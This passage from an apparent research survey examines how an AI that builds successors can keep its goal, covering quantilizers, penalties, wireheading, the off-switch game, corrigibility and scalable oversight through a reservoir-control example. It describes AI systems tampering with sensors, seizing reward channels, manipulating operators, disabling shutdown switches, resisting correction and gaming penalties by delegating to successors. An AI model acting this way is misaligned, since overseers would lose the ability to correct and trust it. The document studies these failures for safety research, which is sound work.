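The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of it acts as well as the original would have, judged by the original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

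The theorem assumes a fair world, as the UDT theorems do, and a perfect optimiser that foresees the effects of every modification. It covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so later versions might behave badly in other situations. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because the agent is defined to maximise the same quantity they use to measure performance.

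The realistic agent preserves whatever goal it starts with, so a predecessor of this kind with a flawed proxy would resist its designers' attempts to correct the mistake. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. A program whose goal is a low reading would keep that goal and have a strong reason to clamp the float.

### Small errors in choosing

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect optimisation. Their agent makes a plan whose expected discounted utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible at the start. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the expected loss from its behaviour at step $t$ onwards, compared with the original policy, can be as large as roughly

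$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most that any agent could lose. The first grows exponentially because a distant loss counts for little today. With $\gamma = 0.9$, losing everything from hour 66 onward is a loss of 10 as valued at that hour, but only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or about 0.0096, as valued today. An agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ might therefore hand over to a worthless successor in 66 hours and still be within its margin. An agent that discounts the future more heavily could do so sooner.

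A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong information doesn't deteriorate in this way. If its utility function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 in this example, whether or not it can modify itself. Small errors in its beliefs or its discount factor also cause losses that don't grow with time.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that nobody corrects it, that it discounts exponentially over an unlimited future, and that it is separate from its environment. If every later version of the agent also stayed within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, the loss would never exceed $\varepsilon$. But nothing in the model guarantees this, and the Löbian obstacle makes it hard to get a general guarantee about how well successors choose.

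The result about wrong goals is reassuring only if the error is small everywhere. Goodhart's law matters most when a proxy is accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong in others. If the sensor rule gives an overflow a score of 1 when its true worth is 0, then $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the formula allows a loss of 20, twice the most that could be lost. The goal is dangerous from the start, even though it doesn't drift.

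### The case for treating them separately

One can reasonably object that these are separate problems that happen to occur together. Goodhart's law applies even without self-reference, as when a central bank targets a statistic or an engineer picks a pumping schedule with a noisy simulator. The Löbian obstacle arises even when the statement Safe(*a*) is exactly right and nobody is searching for a high score.

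This is correct about where the obstacles come from, and it makes sense to study them with different mathematics. But a predecessor has to deal with both before it can hand over to a successor, and the usual way around the Löbian obstacle, relying on evidence, exposes it to Goodhart's law.

That link has been argued for but not proved. Löb's theorem rules out the general proof, but the agent doesn't therefore have to choose by tests. It can put a verified filter between the successor and the gate, or use one of the constructions that let a chain of agents trust each other's proofs of limited claims. The argument applies when the successor itself has to judge what is safe and no such construction covers the case. Even then, the harm from selecting by tests depends on the tests' errors, as with any proxy. The limit on repeated testing is a theorem, but Scrivens derives it from overlapping test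 results without using Löb's theorem.

A closer comparison treats provability as a proxy for truth. Suppose the program's theory contains a false axiom about the sensor, and the shortest proof that a certain dangerous action is safe runs to 5,000 characters. A program that considers only proofs of up to 1,000 characters never finds it, but a replacement that searches up to 10,000 does. The proxy fails only under the stronger search, as in extremal Goodhart. If the theory is sound, everything it proves is true, no matter how extensive the search. But the Löbian obstacle remains, because the program still can't prove that its theory is sound. The comparison is therefore only an analogy, although it does describe a failure the program can't rule out.

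## Can the predecessor limit how hard its successor optimises?

A proxy that fails only under a strong search may be safe under a weak one. A predecessor that can't repair its proxy could therefore limit how hard its successor optimises it. Marklund and colleagues proved that a suitable limit exists, but their theorem doesn't identify it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent with an explicit limit, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximiser.

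### A random draw from the top

A quantilizer needs a proxy score, a fraction *f* and a *trusted distribution* P. P gives each action a probability, for example according to how likely a human would be to take it. The agent then follows three steps:

1. Rank the actions by proxy score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together have probability *f* under P, and discard the rest.
3. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, with the same relative probabilities as before.

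The reservoir program could write 10,000 pumping schedules of the kind its operators write, keep the 100 with the best scores and pick one of those at random. In this case, *f* is 1%. If *f* were 100%, the program would imitate the operators, and as *f* approached zero, it would become a maximiser over the schedules they might write.

Let $e(a)$ be the amount by which the proxy overestimates action $a$, or zero if it doesn't, and let $c$ be the average of $e(a)$ under P. The quantilizer's own distribution, Q, makes each action at most $1/f$ times as likely as P does. Its expected overestimate is therefore

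$$\sum_a Q(a)\,e(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{P(a)}{f}\,e(a)\;=\;\frac{c}{f}$$

With $c = 0.001$ and $f$ = 1%, the bound is 0.1. If worth runs from 0 to 1 and the schedules kept after the cut score 0.95 on average, their average worth is at least 0.85. With $f$ = 0.01%, the bound is 10, which is useless because no overestimate on this scale can exceed 1. A predecessor can also choose the largest expected overestimate it will accept, $r$, and set $f = c/r$.

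The bound doesn't require anyone to know which actions the proxy gets wrong. If an agent makes some action more than $1/f$ times as likely as P does, the bound could fail, because all of the proxy's error might come from that action. Within this limit, an agent gets the highest expected score by making the top-scoring actions exactly $1/f$ times as likely and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

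Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar bound. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance that it appears among *n* draws is at most *n* times its probability under P. Keeping the best of 100 schedules therefore gives the same guarantee as a 1% quantilizer.

### How a smaller fraction helps until it fails

Suppose a schedule's worth is how full the reservoir is at the end of the day, from 0 to 1. The operators' ordinary schedules are spread evenly over this range, and the simulator scores them correctly. But one schedule in 1,000 breaks the wall and leaves the reservoir empty, and the simulator gives it a score of 1, so the average overestimate is 0.001.

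| Fraction kept | Average score | Average worth | Bound on overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.951 | 0.941 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.996 | 0.896 | 0.1 |
| 0.2% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1.000 | 0 | 10 |

Reducing the fraction helps a great deal at first, but from 1% to 0.1% the score rises by only 0.004 while the worth falls from about 0.9 to zero. Operators who see only the score have no reason to stop at 10%. In MIRI's web text, Demski and Garrabrant warn that raising the accepted risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

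Choosing a safe setting requires knowing $c$, which is hard when disasters are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one schedule in 1,000 breaks the wall, the operators would have to see about 3,000 schedules without a breach, which would take about eight years at one schedule a day.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

The operators' records contain a limited number of schedules, so the program needs a way to generate more like them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model, such as a language model, with a suitable prompt or other condition. But the guarantee then applies to the model's distribution, not to the operators' habits. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of generating a disastrous schedule that no operator would write, a 1% quantilizer can raise that chance to one in 100.

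Human behaviour isn't always a safe starting point either. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a precise version of this problem. The proxy may omit both benefits and harms, which may nearly cancel out in the operators' own schedules. A quantilizer can then favour schedules with hidden harms over those with hidden benefits.

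Suppose these omissions make the operators' schedules 0.001 worse than their scores on average, but an individual schedule can be up to 0.01 better than its score. The worst-case average loss for a 1% quantilizer then rises from 0.1 to 1.09. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer's loss has no guaranteed limit either, and the safest policy is to imitate the operators.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxies exploited all three.

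The quantilizers, which learned from the better-scoring human demonstrations, did better than these agents on the true objective in every task. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they kept the top 1%. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where quantilizing would help. These are small games with simple learners, but the comparison with imitation matters because a predecessor gains little from limiting its successor's optimisation if copying people works as well.

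### Many decisions

The bound covers a single draw, so a program that draws again every hour can depart much further from its operators' behaviour. Suppose the operators pump hard in 1% of hours, chosen independently, and hard pumping always scores best. A 1% quantilizer will then pump hard every hour. One hour of hard pumping is harmless, so the hourly overestimate is zero, but 24 in a row send water over the wall. The quantilizer therefore causes an overflow on its first day, which the operators would do about once in 10⁴⁸ days.

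The hourly bound does not limit the harm from combinations of actions across hours. If the harms of each hour just added up, the total would be much easier to control. With an hourly bound of 0.1, a day's expected overestimate would then be at most 2.4.

The program could instead draw a whole day's plan from the top 1% of daily plans. No sequence of actions then becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, but this leaves much less room for improvement. Over 24 hours, it is about as selective as discarding the worst 17% of actions each hour. The scoring must also cover complete plans, including how they respond to whatever happens during the day.

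Keeping each handover within its bound doesn't keep a chain of successors close to anything the first predecessor trusted, because the effects of selection multiply. If each of five generations picks its successor's design from the top 1% of its own trusted distribution, a particular sequence of designs can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without selection.

### Would a quantilizer build a quantilizer?

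In MIRI's web text, Demski and Garrabrant say that quantilization doesn't seem likely to tile, because a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the method when it improves itself or builds another agent. The method restrains how the agent chooses, but the proxy score measures only results, so a replacement that always takes the highest-scoring schedule scores higher than one that draws at random from the top 1%. The tiling theorems for updateless agents don't help, since they cover agents that maximise.

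MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser, even though doing so scores well, if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. How much protection this gives depends on the probabilities and the number of decisions. If the operators would install a maximiser in one decision out of 100,000, a 1% quantilizer would do so in one out of 1,000. If it makes one decision an hour, there is about a 63% chance that within six weeks it will have installed a maximiser, which then makes all later decisions.

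Installing a maximiser may not be bizarre. An engineer writing a scheduling program will naturally write one that picks the schedule with the best score, so a trusted distribution based on what engineers do would give this choice a high probability.

The bound still formally covers delegation, because building a successor is just another action. But $c$ must then include all the harm that any successor in the trusted distribution might cause. To choose a safe *f*, the predecessor would first have to estimate how a more capable agent will behave, which is the problem the quantilizer was meant to avoid.

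### Agents content with good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any action that reaches a set threshold. For example, the reservoir program might accept any action that leaves the sensor showing the reservoir at least 90% full. MIRI acknowledges the obvious objection that such an agent might build a maximiser, because maximising is an extremely effective way to reach a threshold.

Approving a successor is nevertheless best understood for satisficers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proof-based agents, for example, need only a proof that a successor will achieve the goal. Each successor inherits the threshold, but the proof doesn't require it to stop there. The old program would accept a replacement that fills the reservoir to 90% by trying to get the highest reading it can, even if the replacement eventually clamps the float.

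A high threshold can cause problems even without a successor. Kwa and colleagues note that selecting candidates above a threshold could model a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions. Their result on heavy-tailed errors then applies, so as the threshold rises, the agent's actions can end up no better than average.

### Penalties for straying

The predecessor could also have the successor maximise its score minus a penalty, such as the KL penalty used in language-model training, for departing from a reference policy. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, because the KL divergence averages the departure over everything the model does.

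A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. In the earlier example, the model made one kind of overrated answer 10 trillion times as likely while its KL divergence stayed close to zero. A 1% quantilizer has a much larger KL divergence, about 4.6, but it can make that answer at most 100 times as likely. A policy with a small KL divergence can therefore be much more dangerous than one with a large divergence and a limit on each action.

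A fixed cap on the KL divergence may not be enough either. Kwa and colleagues consider a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits a flaw and how extreme each exploit is. Better answers and more extreme exploits both use up the permitted divergence. Once the exploits account for most of the reward, the model can get more reward by giving up answer quality to make the exploits more extreme. They think the true benefit would probably end up near zero, but they argue this informally and do not prove it.

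A bounded proxy score prevents this failure. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.2, the best penalised policy makes no action more than $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the reference policy does. That restores a guarantee like the quantilizer's. The drawback, which Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading agent, is that a bounded reward gives the agent no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. At the reservoir, a minor spill and the collapse of the wall might both score zero.

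Some mixtures of imitation and reward lack this protection. Carey shows that an agent can lose without limit if it picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. If the operators choose among a million equally likely schedules, an agent that always uses one of them makes that schedule a million times as likely, and all the proxy's error might be in that schedule.

Succession creates a further loophole, because the penalty normally applies only to the agent's own actions. Suppose the operators use a risky schedule on 1% of days and install new software on one day in 1,000. If the program uses the risky schedule every day, the KL penalty is 4.6 a day, or about 1,680 a year. If it instead installs a replacement that runs the risky schedule every day, it incurs a single penalty of 6.9. The old program can then go on writing ordinary schedules that nothing carries out, without further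 penalty. To close the loophole, the penalty would have to cover the successor's actions as well, and somebody would have to define which later systems count as successors.

### Limits that researchers have tried in 2026

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restricts training updates to directions taken from a run without reward hacking. On mathematical reasoning tasks, this delayed the model's use of shortcuts and better preserved its performance. The delay is useful if developers stop training in time, but they still need to know when to stop.

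*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports results for another approach, which adjusts how strongly training reinforces each answer. In an environment that allowed reward hacking, the language model Qwen3-4B hacked at a rate of 79.0% without the adjustment and 18.1% with the most effective version of it. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 75.2% to 16.0%. Qwen3-4B's score on the LeetCode programming problems also rose from 11.5 to 20.1, which shows that restraint needn't reduce useful ability. But a model that still hacks at a rate of 16% or more is far from safe enough to design its own successor.

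*Pessimism* lowers an answer's score when the agent is uncertain about it. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the agent still uses best-of-*n* sampling, but first subtracts from each score a penalty for uncertainty, which should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. Suppose a familiar schedule scores 0.9 with a penalty of 0.05, and a strange one scores 1.0 with a penalty of 0.8. The agent chooses the familiar schedule because its reduced score is 0.85, compared with 0.2 for the strange one. The reduced score never exceeds an answer's true worth if the penalty is always at least as large as the proxy's overestimate.

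Subtracting a penalty from the proxy score may survive succession better than quantilizing does. An agent that maximises the reduced score has the same reason to pass it on as any other goal, because a successor that ignored the penalty would score lower on it. But the penalty is then part of the proxy, so the successor also exploits any errors in the penalty.

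## Can the successor learn the goal instead of being given it?

Quantilizers and penalties leave a flawed proxy in place and limit the harm it can do. A predecessor could instead leave the goal unwritten and point the successor to its source. The reservoir's operators can't fully state what they want, but their choices, answers and complaints are evidence that a capable replacement could use well. Demski and Garrabrant describe the challenge as creating *stable pointers* to what the predecessor values, meaning references the successor can follow without gaining a reason to tamper with what they point to.

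### Seizing the reward

The simplest pointer is a reward button. The operators press it when they like what the replacement has done, and the replacement tries to collect as many presses as it can. A capable replacement will work out that it can get more presses by taking over the button than by pleasing the operators, a failure called *wireheading*. It may behave well until it has the chance to take over the button.

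Designers could build the button into the program as a sealed module that issues the rewards and even punishes tampering. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to fail too, because a program whose goal is high output from the module still has an incentive to take control of it.

Changing how the program uses the module removes the motive. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes an *observation-utility* agent, which predicts what will happen under each plan and scores that outcome by its present estimate of the goal, rather than by how much reward it will receive. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of chess, where this kind of agent tries to reach a winning position, while one that maximises reward tries to make its sensors report a win.

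Suppose the replacement has two plans. The first keeps the water at 27 metres, and the sensor reads 27. The second clamps the float at 29 and keeps pumping until water goes over the wall. If the replacement earns a point for each metre on the sensor, the second plan scores 29 and the first scores 27, so it chooses the second. An observation-utility agent predicts the same readings, but it also predicts the flood, and its present estimate of the goal gives a flood a very low score. The clamped float would mislead the agent later, but the agent chooses a plan before it has clamped anything.

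Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this one change removes the problem, while repeated patches to the reward-maximising agent fail. In the reservoir case, the change works only if the estimate of the goal is about the water rather than the sensor reading.

The hard part is therefore the estimate, which Dewey lets the agent learn. Designers supply a set of candidate utility functions and a prior probability for each, and the agent values an action *a* at

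$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid a)\sum_{U} P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability of candidate $U$ given that history.

This formula can also remove an incentive to rig the evidence. Suppose the operators want either cheap power or healthy fish downstream, with equal probability. The program can achieve 0.9 if they want power and 0.4 if they want fish, and pursuing the wrong goal is worth 0. It can ask them honestly, or word the question so that they always answer "power". If its goal were "whatever they answer", the loaded question would be worth 0.9 and the honest one 0.65. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when value-learning agents have this problem and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Dewey's agent avoids it if its probabilities are set so that the answer counts as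 evidence about what the operators already want. It then learns nothing from an answer they would give in either case, so the loaded question is worth only 0.45 and the agent asks honestly.

The post *value learners and wireheading* warns that this protection depends on designers understanding the overall function the agent maximises. If they write a starting goal and rules for updating it, the goal may develop in unexpected ways, including into something much like wireheading.

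### Judging a state from outside it

Asking honest questions doesn't help if the channel that carries the answers is broken. Demski and Garrabrant draw on *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues. In standard reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that state. Once the float has stuck, the sensor reports that all is well however often the program checks. In *decoupled* reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from a different one. For example, the operators in their office might read a description of the stuck float and say what they think of it.

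Suppose there are ten states, two of them corrupt, and feedback from a corrupt state praises both. In the standard arrangement, each corrupt state gets top marks from its only judge. If every state can instead supply a verdict on the other nine, each corrupt state gets eight bad verdicts and one good one, and the program can go with the majority. This fails if most of the judges are corrupt, or if the operators can't understand the description. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point: the original agent has to be in the feedback loop, but it doesn't know enough. (One response is to make the original agent more capable first, by letting it consult many copies of itself.)

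### A game in which only the human knows the goal

People who know that a program is learning from them can also choose to teach it. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues proposed in 2016, therefore treats learning the goal as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R;\theta)$$

which depends on the state of the world $s$, the human's action, the robot's action and a goal $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these after watching what the human does. Solving such games exactly usually takes far too much computation, because the robot has to plan over every set of beliefs it might come to hold.

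In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use a one-round game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the replacement at the reservoir has found a new schedule. It estimates a 70% chance that the operators would value the schedule at +10 and a 30% chance that they would value it at −20.

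| Replacement's choice | Schedule is good (70%) | Schedule is bad (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | +7 |

Waiting is better by 6, because the operators block the schedule only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information, which can't make a rational agent worse off on average.

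The result requires the human's decision to depend on how good the action is. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would have an expected value of only 0.5, and the replacement would do better to disable the switch.

### When deference runs out

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the replacement learns. If it comes to believe that the chance of a bad schedule is 0.1%, waiting gains it only 0.02, and even a brief delay might lose it more than that. The advantage also shrinks if the operators make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer one time in ten, waiting is still worth 5.7 to a replacement that is 70% confident the schedule is good, but above about 95% it would rather act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

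Their example suggests a decent reply. If a replacement that is 99% sure really is right 99% of the time, it serves the operators better by acting than by deferring to people who are wrong one time in ten. Designers also can't just make the program permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that, in their model, the human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

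An off switch is mainly for cases where the confidence is unjustified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a robot a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. A safe plan is worth 1. A risky plan is worth 2 to the human in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case applies. A robot with the error values the risky plan at 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so nothing the human tells it about the case changes its choice, and it also ignores an order to shut down. The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which adds an average loss of 2.5. No case is worth more than 2 to the human, so the human loses on average whatever they do.

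Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to obey the shutdown order. The human can now ask for the safe plan and stop the robot if it does anything else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its aim by a route where the order has no effect, it takes that route and the average is negative again.

Smitha Milli and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted those orders, and defers permanently if the predictions were poor. Carey objects that this can fail when the robot can't tell two actions apart. Suppose the replacement's software records "open the gate" and "test the gate motor" as the same action. It predicts the operators' orders perfectly, passes the trial, and then tests the motor whenever it should open the gate.

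Carey would rather rely on a small module, simple enough to verify, that detects shutdown orders and overrides everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's goal and prior are badly wrong. Carey considers such a design feasible within CIRL but doesn't supply one. The override resembles the filter on the pump and gate, and designing the incentives is the difficult part.

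### Misreading the human

A robot with the right reward function can also be impossible to correct if it misunderstands why people act as they do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack to make one of two shapes, with the person going first. One shape needs two more blocks at the side of the stack, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

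A standard goal-inferring robot assumes that the person acts as they would if they were building alone. Someone who wants the first shape would then certainly place a block at the side, and someone who wants the second would do so half the time. If the robot starts with probability $b$ for the first shape and sees a block at the side, its new probability is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.3$ this is about 0.46, so the robot still favours the second shape and completes it by placing its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the second shape and adds a block at the side. So a person who wants the first shape can't get it if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second.

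The remedy is a robot that assumes people choose their moves to be understood. Someone who wants the second shape can start on top just as well, so placing the first block at the side can signal the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if each goal has its own signals and using them doesn't worsen the result, one round of this reasoning gives the pair the best possible result, as if the robot had known the goal from the start. An algorithm can check for this property and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

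This is a gain, but the person has to know the convention. Someone who wants the second shape but starts at the side will now get the first. The proof also assumes that the person is perfectly rational and will act on even a tiny advantage from signalling. Finally, it assumes that the robot's list of possible goals includes the right one, which is not true of Carey's faulty robot.

### Helping someone who is confused

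In all these games, the human at least knows what they want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine playing the CIRL game with a toddler as the human. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing any goal, or may pursue one that makes sense only given mistaken beliefs about the world. With the right questions, an adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. A successor much more capable than its predecessor is in the same position as that adult.

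Adults have the same weakness. Suppose the replacement asks the operators whether they would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood each year in return for cheaper power, and they say yes. It then asks about a 1% chance of a flood over the next century, and they say no. The two risks are practically identical. The replacement has to act on one of the answers, but if the operators have never thought about the question, it can't learn which answer is "really" theirs by listening further.

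A successor that correctly learns what its predecessor wants may still find it easier to change those wants than to satisfy them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. A successor whose goal is to satisfy people has a reason to hand it out. Treating people's answers as evidence of what they want doesn't help, because the drug changes what they want. Designers could tie the goal to what the operators wanted on the day of the handover, but the successor would then ignore every later change of mind, including those the operators had good reasons for.

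Concern for people's welfare may not remove the incentive either. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a correct welfare goal gives an agent a reason not to destroy people, but no reason to leave their veto alone. Suppose five operators can overrule the replacement and 100,000 people live in the valley. Even if manipulating the operators destroyed their welfare entirely, the valley's total would fall by only 0.005%. If the replacement expects neutralising the veto to raise total welfare by more than that, it still has a reason to manipulate them.

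The calculation assumes that welfare can be added up, that the harm stops with the five operators and that the replacement sees no value in correction. Clark grants that an agent uncertain about its goal could prefer to defer, as in the off-switch game, and that nobody has settled how common agents without that preference are. A replacement that learns its goal well would seem to become less uncertain about it, and so less inclined to defer.

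### Accepting correction and passing it on

*Corrigibility* is meant to cover the case where the successor is both wrong and sure of itself. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong defined it in 2015. In the words that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes, a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite default incentives to resist. In Carey's restatement, such a system should:

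- have an incentive to shut down if someone presses the shutdown button;
- have no incentive to prevent the press;
- have no incentive to press the button itself;
- have an incentive to create other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.

People still disagree about the details. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on an agent encouraging its own shutdown, because perhaps an agent should do so if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

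*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to keep an agent from resisting shutdown or modification. The agent can be uncertain about its goal, as in CIRL. It can be ignorant, planning as if nobody will ever shut it down or modify it. Or designers can make it indifferent, for instance by adding a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it expected from continuing.

Indifference is fragile. In Carey's test of a simple version, the robot keeps its button if avoiding shutdown would leave it slightly worse off, but gets rid of the button if it would gain slightly by using the parts for something else. Carey concludes that this version also fails to preserve shutdown in the agents a robot builds. At the reservoir, an indifferent program would leave the shutdown command out of its replacement to save even a second of computing time.

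An uncertain program has a better reason to build a replacement that defers. In the table above, a replacement that acts without asking is worth 1 to the program and one that waits is worth 7, so the program builds one that waits. This reason disappears once the program is no longer uncertain, and a program with Carey's sign error never has this reason.

Whatever the method, the requirement must also be passed on to later replacements. Otherwise, a program that must build only obedient replacements could build one that obeys every order but doesn't care what its own replacements do, and the third program might then obey nobody. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utility functions guarantees corrigibility in a one-round off-switch game where the human and the AI system may each see only part of the situation. The paper also requires corrigible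 offspring, but offspring can't arise in a single round, so it addresses them only in its analysis of longer interactions.

A successor may also lose the ability to learn from correction even if its shutdown button still works. Wang and colleagues point out that a system which redesigns itself for a narrow score may discard concepts such as consent, deception or harm because they seem redundant. It would then treat corrections that depend on those concepts as noise or isolated exceptions, so its operators couldn't teach it what it had done wrong.

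## Can a weaker agent check a stronger successor one step at a time?

Correction works only if somebody notices the mistakes, and the reservoir's operators can't follow a replacement that compares ten million schedules. But they might be able to check a program slightly better than themselves. If that program is sound, it could help them check a better one, and so on up to the replacement. Using weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems is usually called *scalable oversight*.

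The argument resembles a proof by induction, so it needs a sound first step and a safe way to move from each step to the next. Even human overseers may not provide a sound first step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a suggestion by Irving and Askell that debate, one of the methods below, helps only judges who already have some minimum ability. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they meet that minimum.

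As calculated earlier, if each handover has a 1% chance of losing the goal, the goal survives fifty handovers only 61% of the time. If the chance instead starts at 1% and halves with each handover, the total risk never exceeds 2%. To keep the risk from building up, either the checks must become more reliable as the programs get stronger, or later steps must repair earlier mistakes.

### An overseer with copies of the system to help

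Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a human H trains an agent X with the help of X itself:

1. H takes a question and asks a useful sub-question.
2. A copy of X answers it, and H may then ask others.
3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to predict that answer directly from the question.
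5. The improved X replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats.

At first X answers at random, so H works alone. X soon learns to answer simple questions, which lets H answer slightly harder ones, and then X learns those too. At the reservoir, "Is this schedule safe?" might become "How high will the water get?" and "How much can the wall take?" Nobody has to write down the intended goal, because X learns it from how H weighs the answers, for example when H balances cheap power against a small risk of flooding.

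The method requires H and several copies of X to do better together than one copy alone, though the improvement can be small. But errors could accumulate. If every question depends on three sub-questions, a question four levels up depends on 81 basic answers. If each basic answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 81 are right only 44% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, X had to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 63 times. This question is easy to split, since 32 shuffles are 16 shuffles done twice. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, so errors didn't overwhelm it. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. However, a fixed algorithm split the questions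 in place of a human, so the experiments give no evidence that people can split messy real questions.

MIRI raises a different objection, that H must also avoid sub-questions that set off badly aimed searches. Suppose H asks the copies to score ten million pumping schedules in the simulator and report the best. Each sub-question is harmless, but together they are a brute-force search, and the winning schedule may score highest because of the simulator's errors. That would be an instance of Goodhart's law, which the procedure was meant to avoid.

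*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which H, again with the model's help, also inspects the model whenever training changes it. This is close to the induction the operators want, although any flaw in the model is also a flaw in H's assistant.

### Two agents and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question and give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

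Suppose one agent claims that a schedule is safe. The other replies that the water will go over the wall if the storm comes early. The first points out that the gate opens at 28 metres, and the second answers that the gate's motor is away for repair that night. The operators can check whether the motor is away without understanding the rest of the schedule. They have seen only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but if both agents argue as well as possible, its outcome is evidence about all the others. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can count the final score of an expert game and learn something about who played better.

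All of this depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, but they also prove what debate could achieve under ideal conditions. They replace the human with a judge H that runs in polynomial time. If Alice makes one statement $x$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, Alice can win on question $q$ exactly when

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

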